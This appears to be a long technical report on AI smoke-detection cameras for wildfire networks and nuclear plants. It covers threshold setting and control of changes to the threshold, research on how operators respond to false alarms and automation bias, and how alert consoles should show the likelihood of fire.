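(total loss + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the new image. For 199 images and a 5 percent target, the total loss can be at most 9. If every loss is 0 or 1, that allows at most nine misses, the same as setting the threshold at the tenth-lowest score.

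The choice of loss needs care because the main losses that Andéol and colleagues use for this step only measure whether the detector keeps at least as many boxes as there are real objects, wherever those boxes are. A box on a cloud would make up for a missed plume. Taylor and colleagues reran the method on ordinary photographs and closely reproduced its results for the threshold, with an error of 2.0 percent compared with the published 1.9 percent and a target of 2 percent. For their own work on road scenes, they switched to a loss that counts an object as found only if a box matches it.

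In their results, the single threshold that missed 25 percent of objects in fog exceeded the 20 percent target for missed objects in 98 percent of 200 random splits. Using a separate threshold for each kind of weather lowered the miss rate to about 19 percent in every kind in that collection, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. At night, in a different collection, meeting the same target produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. An alarm system with that threshold would raise an alarm on almost every night-time frame.

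Even those thresholds could not have met a much stricter cap, because the detector did not find 11 to 18 percent of the objects at any threshold. The system also needs information about the weather, and the team's attempts to recognise fog from the camera alone didn't work well.

When Taylor and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise the expected cost of errors, setting a separate one for each kind of weather changed that cost by no more than 3 percent in either direction. That makes sense, since a box with a 10 percent chance of being real is equally worth checking in sun and in fog. A network that has promised to keep to a cap at night needs a separate night threshold, but one that minimises total cost may do nearly as well with a single threshold.

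Fire networks will usually have too few recorded fires to set a separate threshold for every condition. Dividing 199 fires among four kinds of weather leaves about 50 for each, too few for a 1 percent cap on missed fires. Giving each of 1,000 cameras its own 5 percent cap would take at least 19,000 recorded fires, but ALERTCalifornia supported the response to about 3,600 incidents in a year. A workable compromise is to pool fires from many cameras into a few broad groups, such as day and night, and set the cap for each group. False alarms can be counted separately for every camera, because footage without fires is plentiful. A camera that exceeds its share of the false-alarm budget at its group's threshold needs a different view, a second camera or more of the analysts' time.

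### Who owns the threshold

Whoever is accountable for a missed fire should set the alarm threshold. In a plant this is the manager of the fire protection programme, and in a wildfire network it is the fire agency or utility that acts on the alarms. A vendor can calculate the threshold, but it has an incentive to prefer fewer false alarms because customers see false alarms every day and rarely see a missed fire. Operators on shift have a similar incentive on a busy night, so they shouldn't be able to change the threshold alone.

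Nuclear practice already has most of the rules needed for controlling changes to the threshold. In their 2021 study, Al Rashdan and colleagues call for an exact definition of who controls the software, and they include configuration data among the items to be controlled. A threshold is configuration data, even though changing it takes seconds and doesn't alter the model. The controls they recommend for retraining should therefore also cover the threshold, including verification by competent people who didn't produce the change. The designer may propose the acceptance criteria, but a separate team confirms that the system meets them. Al Rashdan and colleagues warn that quick fixes that skip this process are a significant source of faults in finished products.

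Under the older, prescriptive fire rules, a plant also needs a safety evaluation on file for each change to its fire protection programme. If a camera has replaced a human fire watch, raising its threshold reduces the camera's ability to detect fires, so it should count as such a change.

Wildfire networks have no equivalent rules, but they could use the same approach with less paperwork. The following checks would suit either setting.

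| Change | What the owner should require |
|---|---|
| Higher threshold | A new miss rate on stored fires, with smoke-only fires shown separately, and approval by a second person |
| Lower threshold | A new alarm count on recent ordinary footage, compared with the budget |
| New detector version, image-score rule, minimum box score or duplicate-removal limit | A newly calculated threshold and both of the checks above |
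| New camera, new view or unfamiliar season | A new alarm count, and a check that the stored fires still resemble what the camera sees |

A temporary increase in the threshold, for example during a week of fog, should expire automatically. Software that adjusts thresholds itself needs approval for its formula and for the highest threshold it may set.

Software updates belong on the list even when the model stays the same. Taylor and colleagues ran one detector with the same code on single images and then on batches of eight. Its average precision fell from 45.1 to 10.7 because the code misplaced the boxes when it processed images in batches. The confidence scores hardly changed, so an alarm based on the highest score would still have gone off, but the box would have marked the wrong part of the image.

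## How people respond to uncertain alarms

The threshold determines how often a camera system raises an alarm, but the operator still has to respond correctly. In experiments, people ignore many alarms when most are false, and they search less carefully when an automated aid is usually right. Most of these experiments used students in simulated control rooms. Studies of fire operators responding to camera alarms are hard to find, so the evidence mostly comes from other alarm systems.

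### Compliance and reliance

An operator can depend on an alarm system in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent. Meyer drew this distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) measures both as percentages. Compliance is the share of bags flagged by an aid that the screener also stops, and reliance is the share of unflagged bags that the screener lets through. A camera network could calculate compliance from its alarm log, but a higher figure isn't always better. In the earlier example, analysts passed on 175 of 220 alarms, so compliance was 80 percent. Only 82 percent of the alarms were real, so full compliance would have meant passing on every false one too.

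False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, meaning operators' willingness to act when an alarm sounds. They lower precision, the share of alarms that are real fires, which is what an operator needs to know at that moment. Missed fires should mainly reduce reliance, the tendency to assume there is no fire when the system is silent, because that assumption is then more often wrong.

Fire camera operators see much more evidence of false alarms than of misses. On the example network of 1,000 cameras, only 0.86 percent of raw alarms are real. Of the 1.4 million frames that raise no alarm, only 14 contain smoke, or about one in 100,000, even though the detector misses almost 5 percent of the frames with smoke. An operator would therefore learn to doubt the alarms within an hour, but could work for months without noticing a miss.

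### Testing whether the two are separate

Dixon and Wickens tested the distinction between reliance and compliance with pilots who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored four gauges with the help of an alarm. More misses affected only reliance. More false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, but the measurements were too imprecise to be sure. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues added eye tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005). Pilots who got frequent false alarms spent more time looking at the gauges and less on their other tasks, although in theory only misses should have had this effect.

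Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, then ran a more sensitive test with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key when the gauge went out of its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and the other three each had a different one.

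| Aid | Real alarms | False alarms | Failures missed by the aid | Seconds to respond after a real alarm | Agreement with correct silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 93% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 | 92% |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 | 82% |

Misses had no measurable effect on compliance, since students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as quickly as those with the perfect one. False alarms made responses about four times slower, probably because students checked the gauge first. Students without an aid took 0.91 seconds on comparable trials, which was faster than students whose aid caught every failure but often gave false alarms.

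False alarms also reduced reliance. While the aid was silent, students in the false-alarm group followed the target less accurately than students with no aid. Their aid never missed a failure, so they had no reason to watch the gauge during silence, but they apparently did. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm immediately and may then distrust the whole system, whereas they may never notice a miss. Later results are mixed, but *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites several studies that also found that false alarms affected both compliance and reliance.

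Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses and that designers should account for this when setting thresholds. That conclusion doesn't carry over to a large camera network. The students in the study had the gauge in front of them and caught about 95 percent of the failures the miss-prone aid missed. An operator can't watch 1,000 cameras that closely. The result is more relevant to a plant control room where someone can see the few monitored areas on a screen.

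### How many alarms people ignore

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or not at all, after many false ones. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90 percent of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. If a quarter of the alarms were real, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. The rest responded to all alarms or to none.

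Some people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are real, a strategy called probability matching. It works badly when they can't tell which alarms are real. Suppose 30 percent are real and someone responds to a random 30 percent. They make the right decision for 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58 percent of alarms, whereas ignoring every alarm would be right 70 percent of the time. With raw fire alarms, of which 0.86 percent are real, random matching would miss more than 99 percent of the real ones.

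Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of precision in a simulated chemical plant. In their first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers of product. The system flagged 80 percent of the faulty containers and 40 percent of the good ones. The team set precision at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent by changing how common faults were. Students first practised on 100 containers and then saw the true error counts. They could not check individual alarms.

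When 10 percent of alarms were correct, students responded to only about 16 percent of all alarms by the second half of the experiment. When 70 or 90 percent were correct, they responded to nearly all alarms. These are averages, and individual students' strategies differed widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

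All-or-nothing responses were far more common than Bliss and colleagues had found. Practice and exact information about the error rates may explain the difference, since the students' responses became more extreme in the second half. If the same happens at work, experienced operators could be more likely than new ones to dismiss a whole class of alarms.

Ignoring alarms was sensible in this experiment because a correct decision earned two points, a wrong one lost two whether it was a miss or a false alarm, and students who ignored alarms had more time for arithmetic. For a fire operator, missing a fire is far worse than having to check an alarm, so even an alarm with a 0.86 percent chance of being real can be worth checking when there is time.

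Fire analysts also have an advantage over these students, because their alarms usually come with a picture. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants in all. When people could check alarms against other data, the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically, even if checking took more effort. But this result depended on their workload from other tasks. When Scientific American described Sonoma County's dispatch centre, dispatchers there answered emergency calls as well as watching a wall of camera images for smoke and receiving the AI system's alerts.

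Field evidence on ignored alarms comes mostly from the public rather than from control rooms. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports on Carnation, a town with repeated false evacuation alarms. The mayor describes driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that nobody else came, and one resident says she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. This clearly illustrates the cry-wolf effect, but unlike camera operators, residents can't check the danger on a camera, and they have to leave home to respond.

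### False alarms in weather warnings

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the cry wolf effect with 354 psychology students who managed road maintenance for a town. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the cheapest policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. A decision aid recommended for or against salting, using a threshold that differed between groups. Some students also saw the probability of freezing.

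The table covers the experiment's 60 nights, 18 of which had freezing temperatures. A compliance score of 1 means that students who received the advice made the recommended choice no more often than students who didn't.

| Aid recommends salt at | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezing nights covered | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 56 | 38 (68%) | 18 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
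| 20% chance | 45 | 29 (64%) | 16 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% chance | 30 | 18 (60%) | 12 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% chance | 15 | 8 (53%) | 7 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Students followed and trusted the advice less, and made worse decisions, with the aid that recommended salt most often than with the 20 percent threshold. The effect was moderate. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn's conclusion that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" in noncompliance. Some of the students' distrust was justified, because an aid with a 10 percent threshold recommends salting on nights when salting isn't worth the cost.

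Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent removed 11 false alarms but didn't significantly improve compliance or decisions. In this experiment, each increase in the threshold also left more freezing nights without a warning. Showing the probability improved both compliance and decisions. At the 20 percent threshold, it reduced the average expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991, compared with $920 for the best possible policy. These results give a fire network reason not to rely on a higher threshold to restore operators' trust.

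Showing a probability can make people less likely to act when the probability is low but still high enough to justify action. In an earlier version of the road-salting task, the cheapest policy was to salt when the chance of freezing was at least 17 percent. When the chance was between 17 and 23 percent, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. An operator who sees "1 percent chance of fire" might similarly dismiss an alarm that is worth checking.

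### The 70 percent claim

Designers sometimes cite 70 percent as the minimum reliability for an automated aid. The figure comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), which combined 35 results from 20 studies to compare people's performance with and without an aid at different levels of reliability. On average, people performed worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70 percent.

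The average doesn't show that different kinds of error can affect people differently. Both imperfect aids in the 32-student experiment were right in 60 percent of trials. Students using the one prone to false alarms were clearly worse at detecting failures than students without an aid, but the one prone to misses had no statistically significant effect. In another monitoring experiment, a miss-prone alarm that was 68.75 percent reliable still helped people detect problems, though they had to pay closer attention and did worse on a second task.

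False alarms don't always have a predictable effect either. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people watching road scenes ignored warning sounds that included false alarms, whether the sounds were highly reliable or not. The paper notes that this contradicts earlier studies in which performance rose with reliability, but it also cites driving-simulator studies in which people complied about equally often at different false alarm rates.

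For fire cameras, the larger problem is that reliability is defined as the share of all decisions that are right, which shows almost nothing about whether a fire alarm is useful. The example detector is right about 97.7 percent of frames, far above the supposed minimum, yet more than 99 percent of its alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.98 percent of frames.

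Whether an aid is worse than none also depends on what it replaces. Even a poor detector may be useful on a remote ridge, where it could find a fire that nobody else would see, provided that its false alarms don't take staff away from other work. In a plant, the same detector could be worse than the person it replaced.

### Alarms in levels

Operators may respond better if an alarm shows how likely a real event is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested this in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Participants tracked a target while deciding whether sets of four numbers came from a "signal" or from noise. A monitoring system used colours or a synthetic voice to indicate several levels of signal likelihood. The graded alarms helped participants divide their attention between the two tasks and gave them information they used in their decisions, without necessarily adding to their mental workload.

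Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded alarms with on-off alarms in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. People with graded alarms reported more trust, complied more and did better on both the alarm task and a second task. When participants could also check alarms against the underlying data, performance on the alarm task improved with either system. Checking reduced performance on the second task only with on-off alarms. The best results came from combining graded alarms with the option to check.

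Levels help an operator decide what to check first, but they don't give the detector any new information about the fire. Suppose the example network divides its 33,399 raw alarms into two levels, with an invented split:

| Level | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely smoke | 180 | 420 | 30% |
| Possible smoke | 106 | 32,693 | 0.3% |

The upper level would now be precise enough for most operators to take seriously. But if they ignored the lower level, they would miss 106 smoke frames in addition to the 14 the detector misses, and the miss rate would rise from about 5 to 40 percent. The lower level would also contain much of the faint, distant smoke that is most useful to find early. The boundary between the levels would in effect become the alarm threshold, even though no one had approved that change.

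### Showing the model's confidence

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked participants to use census information to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a model. When they saw the model's confidence for each case, they followed its advice more when it was confident and less when it was not. Their trust therefore matched the model's accuracy better, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate.

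This is probably because doubting the model helps only if the person has information the model lacks. When the model's prediction of someone's income was uncertain, participants often had no better way to judge. A fire analyst may have local knowledge or a second camera. But if the analyst has only the same hazy picture as the model, a score of 0.5 mostly confirms that the picture is unclear.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that people made poor use of an automated aid even though they could see how certain it was. Participants judged whether a signal was present, with an aid that gave both a verdict and an estimate of its certainty. At a neutral threshold, the aid would find about 93 percent of signals, with a false alarm rate of 7 percent. Participants' performance with the aid was close to that of the least efficient method the researchers modelled for combining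 their own judgement with the aid's, mainly because they gave the aid too little weight. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

People can also follow bad advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants followed an automated aid's advice on 68 percent of the trials in which it was wrong. Those who reported more trust complied more, but the correlation was only 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in compliance. To find out whether a new display works, a network should therefore measure what its operators do instead of asking whether they trust it.

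These results can be reconciled with the road-salting experiment, where showing probabilities helped. Those students had to weigh a known cost against a chance of freezing, and the probability was the information they lacked. A calibrated probability could also help a fire dispatcher, who faces a similar problem when choosing whether to send a crew. But an analyst trying to tell smoke from cloud has a different task, and a score may add little to what the picture already shows.

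### What the human check misses

Neal Driscoll of ALERTCalifornia has said that a firefighter will always verify its AI detections because, as All Things FirstNet quotes him, "we need to keep noise down and false positives down." A human check can do that, but it can't recover a fire the detector missed, and it can add misses if an analyst dismisses a real alarm.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the pictures did. Haste caused part of this increase. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct an answer they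 had just given.

Training doesn't stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied radiologists. They added mammograms with known results to a screening clinic's ordinary work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers there, compared with 12 percent when half the cases showed cancer.

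For a fire analyst, the relevant frequency is the share of reviewed alarms that are real. About one in 117 raw alarms from the example network shows smoke, which is close to the rarest condition in the tool search. In the 2019 trial on 65 cameras, 21 percent of notifications were real after tuning and grouping. A higher share of real alarms should therefore help analysts recognise smoke as well as save them time, though nobody seems to have measured this effect in a fire network.

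Early smoke is hard to see even when it is common. Lab members missed some of it in the SmokeyNet test, but they couldn't follow the plume for several minutes, whereas an analyst often can.

### Automation bias

Automation can change how carefully a person looks. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separate two effects in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Automation bias leads people to follow incorrect advice, as when an analyst sends a crew to a cloud because the software labelled it "smoke". Complacency leads them to overlook a problem when the advice is missing, for example because a control-room operator has stopped looking at the screens when no alarm has sounded.

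People with relevant expertise make such errors too. In *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and colleagues, 1999), clinicians using diagnostic software abandoned their own correct diagnosis for the software's wrong one in 6 percent of cases. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, researchers have observed complacency in both experts and novices, and it is more likely with highly reliable systems. Even when an aid was unreliable, people noticed fewer of its errors than they did problems when working manually.

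A box around suspected smoke may also draw attention away from the rest of the picture. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) tested how people search mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. People missed far fewer cancers when the mark was in the right place, which the paper interprets as a sign that they relied too much on the mark. They also missed fewer cancers when the software presented its marks using a method called "confirm" (21 percent) than one called "interactive" (32 percent), without more false alarms.

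Analysts most need to look outside the detector's box when it surrounds a cloud in a frame that also contains a faint plume. An analyst who looks only inside the box would correctly reject the cloud but miss the fire.

### When the person and the detector miss the same fires

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe "apparent" over-reliance as a recognised source of bad outcomes. The word "apparent" matters because a person who misses what the computer missed may have looked carefully, and the target may have been hard for both to detect.

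Suppose a plant has both a fire detector and an operator watching the screens. The detector misses 5 percent of fires and the operator misses 20 percent. If their errors were independent, together they would miss only 1 percent. But if the operator misses 60 percent of the fires that the detector misses, together they miss 3 percent. This could happen because small or hidden fires are hard for both to detect, or because the operator looks less carefully while the alarm is silent. Better training might help operators keep looking carefully, but it would do little to help them see small or hidden fires.

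Analysts are less able to filter out false alarms when they make the same errors as the detector. A wisp of cloud that the detector misclassifies as smoke is likely to look like smoke to an analyst too, especially one who has only one image and a few seconds to decide.

As with a pair of detectors, a plant or network should therefore test the detector and the person together on the same fires.

### From student experiments to fire operators

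The general patterns probably apply to fire operators, but the exact percentages probably don't, partly because a larger share of alarms were real in the main alarm experiments than among raw fire alarms.

| Setting | People | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 56 students | 10 to 90% |
| Dixon and colleagues, aid prone to false alarms | 8 students | 56% |
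| LeClerc and Joslyn | 354 students | 32 to 47% |
| 2019 wildfire camera trial, after tuning | Notification recipients | 21% |
| Example network, raw alarms | Analysts | 0.86% |

The tuned system's precision in the 2019 trial falls within the range that Manzey and colleagues tested, so their results are a reasonable guide to whether people would ignore some of its alarms. The precision of the raw alarms was less than a tenth of the lowest they tested, so applying the results to those alarms requires extrapolation.

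Fire operators have more at stake than the few dollars or points in these experiments, which should make them less willing to ignore alarms. They know the terrain, can often watch a plume develop and can ask a colleague. But they work whole shifts, while the main part of Manzey and colleagues' first experiment lasted less than half an hour. The students in the gauge experiment also learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas an operator who dismisses a real alarm may never find out, especially if the fire goes out by itself or somebody else reports it hours later.

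The effect of rare targets has the strongest evidence, because it appeared among radiologists during their normal work. A fire network could run a similar test by adding past camera alarms that showed real smoke to its analysts' queue and counting how many they dismiss. The software would have to stop these alarms before they reached a dispatcher, and the test would need enough separate fires to give a useful miss rate.

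## What to tell operators and what to put on record

An operator has a minute or two to decide what to do about an alarm, so they mostly need evidence about that alarm and that camera. Safety managers, buyers and regulators need error rates and the conditions in which testers measured them, because they have to judge how a system performs over years.

### What existing consoles show

Public descriptions of fire camera consoles are patchy, and most come from the organisations that build them. The most detailed is ALERTCalifornia's *When the AI Sees Smoke*, which is undated developer documentation, so the version that dispatchers use may differ. When the detection software flags a frame, the camera's arrow on the map turns red and pulses, and a badge appears on the camera's picture. Clicking the badge opens the flagged frames, newest first. The operator can replay the last 25 in about eight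 seconds, magnify part of a frame, or point the camera at the suspected smoke with one click. Some detections include a short video clip. The player marks the frames that contain a detection box and shows the confidence for the current frame, such as "smoke 90%".

In the documentation's example, the badge reads "AI - 60", with no explanation of the number. It could mean 60 percent confidence or a 60-degree image, since the software also sorts detections into 60-degree and 360-degree images. Dispatchers presumably learn in training which it is, but the number is easy to misread without a unit.

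When ALERTCalifornia publicised the system in 2023, it said that each alert comes with a percentage of certainty and an estimated location, and that trained staff confirm it before firefighters respond. An intelligence officer who works with the system told the television station KESQ that the red box "needs a second set of eyes". ALERTCalifornia didn't say whether anyone had compared the percentages with the share of alerts that were real fires. Cal Fire gives feedback after detections, so the data for that comparison should exist.

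According to Pano AI's *PANO RAPID DETECT*, the company's analysts review every detection, and customers receive alerts only for confirmed incidents. The alerts arrive by email or text message with GPS coordinates. The page mentions no score. In June, Pano AI (2026) added a timeline of each incident with room for comments, alerts limited to chosen counties, and information about prescribed burns, which land managers light on purpose.

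Other systems also place a person between detection and response. In *Wildfire Smoke Detection System*, duty staff receive the suspicious stretch of video with the detection results, and the platform sends texts and voice calls only after they confirm a serious fire. The alerts page of Pyronear, another camera platform, lists the day's unacknowledged alerts. Dryad's system uses gas sensors instead of cameras, but its console has two alarm levels, fire alerts and warnings. Dryad's *How does the Alert Center work* explains that a fire alert opens a pop-up that stays on screen whatever else the user is looking at.

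No nuclear plant or supplier seems to have published what an operator would see from a trained fire detector.

### Six ways to express likelihood

Suppose a network of 60 cameras raised 1,530 alerts in 90 days, after repeats were grouped, and 180 of them were fires. (The network and all its figures are invented.) The software sorts alerts into two levels. Fires accounted for 71 of the 240 alerts marked "check now" and 109 of the 1,290 marked "check soon". A new "check now" alert arrives with an image score of 0.62. The console could show the likelihood that it is a fire in six ways.

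| Format | What the operator reads |
|---|---|
| Raw score | Smoke 0.62 |
| Corrected probability | 30% chance of fire |
| Frequency | Of 100 alerts like this, 30 were fires |
| Words | Possible fire |
| Levels | Check now |
| No number | A picture with a box |

The raw score belongs in the log, where engineers can trace it, and not on the alert. Although it is easy to display, most people will read 0.62 as 62 percent, about twice the real chance here, and the same score may correspond to a different chance after the next software update.

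A probability corrected for the rarity of fires suits a dispatcher who has to weigh the chance of fire against the cost of sending a crew. But people can misread a percentage when they aren't told what it is a percentage of. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30 percent chance of rain meant. New York was the only city where a majority chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow. In the four European cities, people more often thought that it would rain for 30 percent of the time or over 30 percent of the area. An operator could similarly read "30% smoke" as the share of the detection box that smoke fills, or as the thickness of the plume.

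A frequency avoids this because it is a count of specific cases. Its supporters often cite research on natural frequencies, which are counts of cases instead of percentages. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage asked people to work out the chance of a disease from its base rate and a test's error rates. Participants got 16 percent of the answers right with percentages and 46 percent with counts. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found a smaller benefit, with correct answers rising from about 4 to 24 percent.

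That research applies only partly to a console. Participants had to combine the base rate and the error rates themselves, whereas the software has already done this for the operator. Counts may therefore help more in training, where trainers can use them to explain why most alarms are false, than on the alert itself.

The frequency format also depends on good records. If the log counts every dismissed alert as a false alarm, that will include fires that analysts wrongly dismissed, and the frequency will be too low. Somebody has to compare dismissed alerts with later fire reports. "Alerts like this" needs a definition too. A group that covers all cameras and seasons may hide that dawn alerts from one foggy valley are almost never fires, but a small group gives an imprecise estimate. If six of twenty alerts were fires, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent, compared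 with 24 to 36 percent for 71 of 240.

Showing that range probably wouldn't lower operators' trust much. In five experiments with 5,780 people, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues found that numerical ranges lowered readers' trust only slightly, while verbal statements that a figure was uncertain lowered it more (*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, 2020). But the operator will do the same thing at 24 percent as at 36, so the range can go in a details panel. The range also describes uncertainty in the average for this group of alerts, which an operator could easily mistake for uncertainty about this particular plume.

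Phrases such as "very likely" are quick to read, but people disagree about what they mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its phrases fixed ranges, so that "very likely" means at least 90 percent and "unlikely" means at most 33 percent. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested these phrases in 24 countries. Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Printing the range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the IPCC's.

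Likelihood words can also discourage operators from checking alerts that are probably false but still worth checking. On the IPCC's scale, a real fire is "unlikely" for the 30 percent alert and "exceptionally unlikely" for the raw alarms of the 1,000-camera network described earlier, where 0.86 percent of them are real. Few operators would hurry to check an alert labelled "exceptionally unlikely", although a missed fire may cost thousands of times more than a check. "Possible fire" sounds more urgent but could cover almost any probability.

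Levels avoid this problem if their names describe what to do instead of how likely a fire is. The experiments on graded alarms also give some support for using them. But operators may ignore the lower level, which on the invented network included 109 of the 180 fires. A network that uses levels should therefore set a time limit for checking lower-level alarms and record how often operators meet it.

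There is a case for leaving out the confidence score. In the experiments on displayed confidence, seeing the score often didn't improve people's decisions, and an analyst with a clear picture may learn little from it. But a dispatcher who has only a text message can't judge the picture, so they need to know how reliable the alert is.

Analysts should probably see a level that indicates how soon to check an alert and, beside it, how many such alerts in 100 are fires. The dispatcher needs a different frequency, because the analyst's check has changed the odds. If analysts on the invented network passed on 175 of the 180 real alerts and 27 of the 1,350 false ones, about 87 of every 100 confirmed alerts would be fires. Forwarding the original "30 in 100" to the dispatcher would badly understate the chance of a fire.

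That recommendation is a judgement based on indirect evidence. Budescu, Gigerenzer and van der Bles mostly studied members of the public or students reading at their own pace, and nobody seems to have compared these six formats among fire operators. A network could test two of the formats by alternating them between shifts and seeding the queue with past alerts whose outcomes are known. It should compare how many fires operators dismiss with each format and how long their checks take.

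### What else belongs on the alert

The likelihood that an alert is real is only a starting point, because the operator has to find out whether this particular alert is a fire. The images are the most important evidence for that. The operator should be able to see the whole frame as well as the part inside the detection box, look at some frames from before the first detection, and move the camera. ALERTCalifornia's console already has most of these features.

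The time since the first detection helps an operator judge whether the smoke is real, because smoke that has grown for four minutes from a fixed point is more convincing than a patch that appeared in one frame. It also shows the operator how much time has passed before the alert, which the time of the newest frame alone doesn't show.

The alert should also give the reason for the uncertainty in plain words. A score doesn't show whether the operator should keep watching because the picture is ambiguous, or take over the camera because its scene is unlike the training data. If the software can't identify the reason, "cause of uncertainty unknown" is better than an invented explanation.

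Finally, the operator needs the status of every camera that covers the location. When a second camera detects nothing, that is evidence against a fire only if the camera is working and has the location in view.

Here is how the alert on the invented network might look.

| Field | Camera 14, 15:07 |
|---|---|
| Action | Check now |
| Past alerts at this level | 30 of 100 were fires (71 of 240, April to June) |
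| Pictures | Latest frame with box, all frames since 14:50, zoom |
| First detected | 15:03, in four of the five frames since; patch is growing, base has not moved |
| Location | 9 to 14 km west-southwest, estimated from one camera |
| Why the system is unsure | Thin smoke and dust look alike at this distance |
| Camera 14 | Working; latest frame 20 seconds old; within tested conditions |
| Camera 9 | Working; no detection; a ridge hides the lower slope |
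| Camera 22 | Not working since 13:40 |
| Known sources | No burn permit; ploughing reported nearby |

The raw score is left out on purpose. The distance estimate is wide, so a dispatcher can see that a crew shouldn't be sent to a single point on the map. "No detection" from camera 9 is weak evidence because of the ridge, and an operator who wasn't told about the ridge might treat it as independent evidence that there is no fire. The ploughing makes dust more likely but doesn't rule out fire, since farm machinery can start one.

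### What silence means

How much comfort an operator can take from the absence of an alarm depends on the miss rate, on whether a camera can see the place, and on how likely a fire was to begin with. If *b* is the chance of fire beforehand, *m* the miss rate for fires in view and *v* the share of fires there that a camera can see, the share of all fires that raise no alarm is

*q* = 1 − *v*(1 − *m*)

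Ignoring the small chance of a false alarm, the chance of fire after silence is

P(fire | no alarm) = *bq* / (*bq* + 1 − *b*)

Suppose a caller reports smoke in a valley, and the dispatcher thinks from experience that half of such reports are real. The camera has a miss rate of 8 percent and hasn't raised an alarm.

| View of the valley | Fires that raise no alarm | Chance of fire after silence |
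|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 8% | 7% |
| 60% of fires visible | 45% | 31% |
| Hidden by fog | 100% | 50% |

When fog blocks a camera's view, the absence of an alarm doesn't make a fire any less likely. Dispatchers who don't know about the fog could take the missing alarm as a reason not to send a crew.

On a day without a report, the same difference is hard to notice. If the chance of a fire in the valley at that moment is 1 in 5,000, the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 62,000 with a full view and 1 in 11,000 with a partial one. Both chances are so small that operators can't learn from experience which kind of view they have, so the console has to show it.

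Large areas may have no camera coverage. Firehouse's *FireFusion 2025* (2025) reported that cameras cover 80 to 85 percent of California. In the rest of the state, an empty map is not evidence that there is no fire.

On ALERTCalifornia's map, a camera with a smoke detection can look the same as one without. *Tuning the Map* lists red arrows for AI detections, black for online cameras and grey for offline ones. Users without permission to see AI results get an ordinary arrow even when the software has detected smoke. Users with permission can switch off some kinds of detection on their own device. If they switch off video detections, a camera whose only detection is a video clip no longer lights up anywhere on their console.

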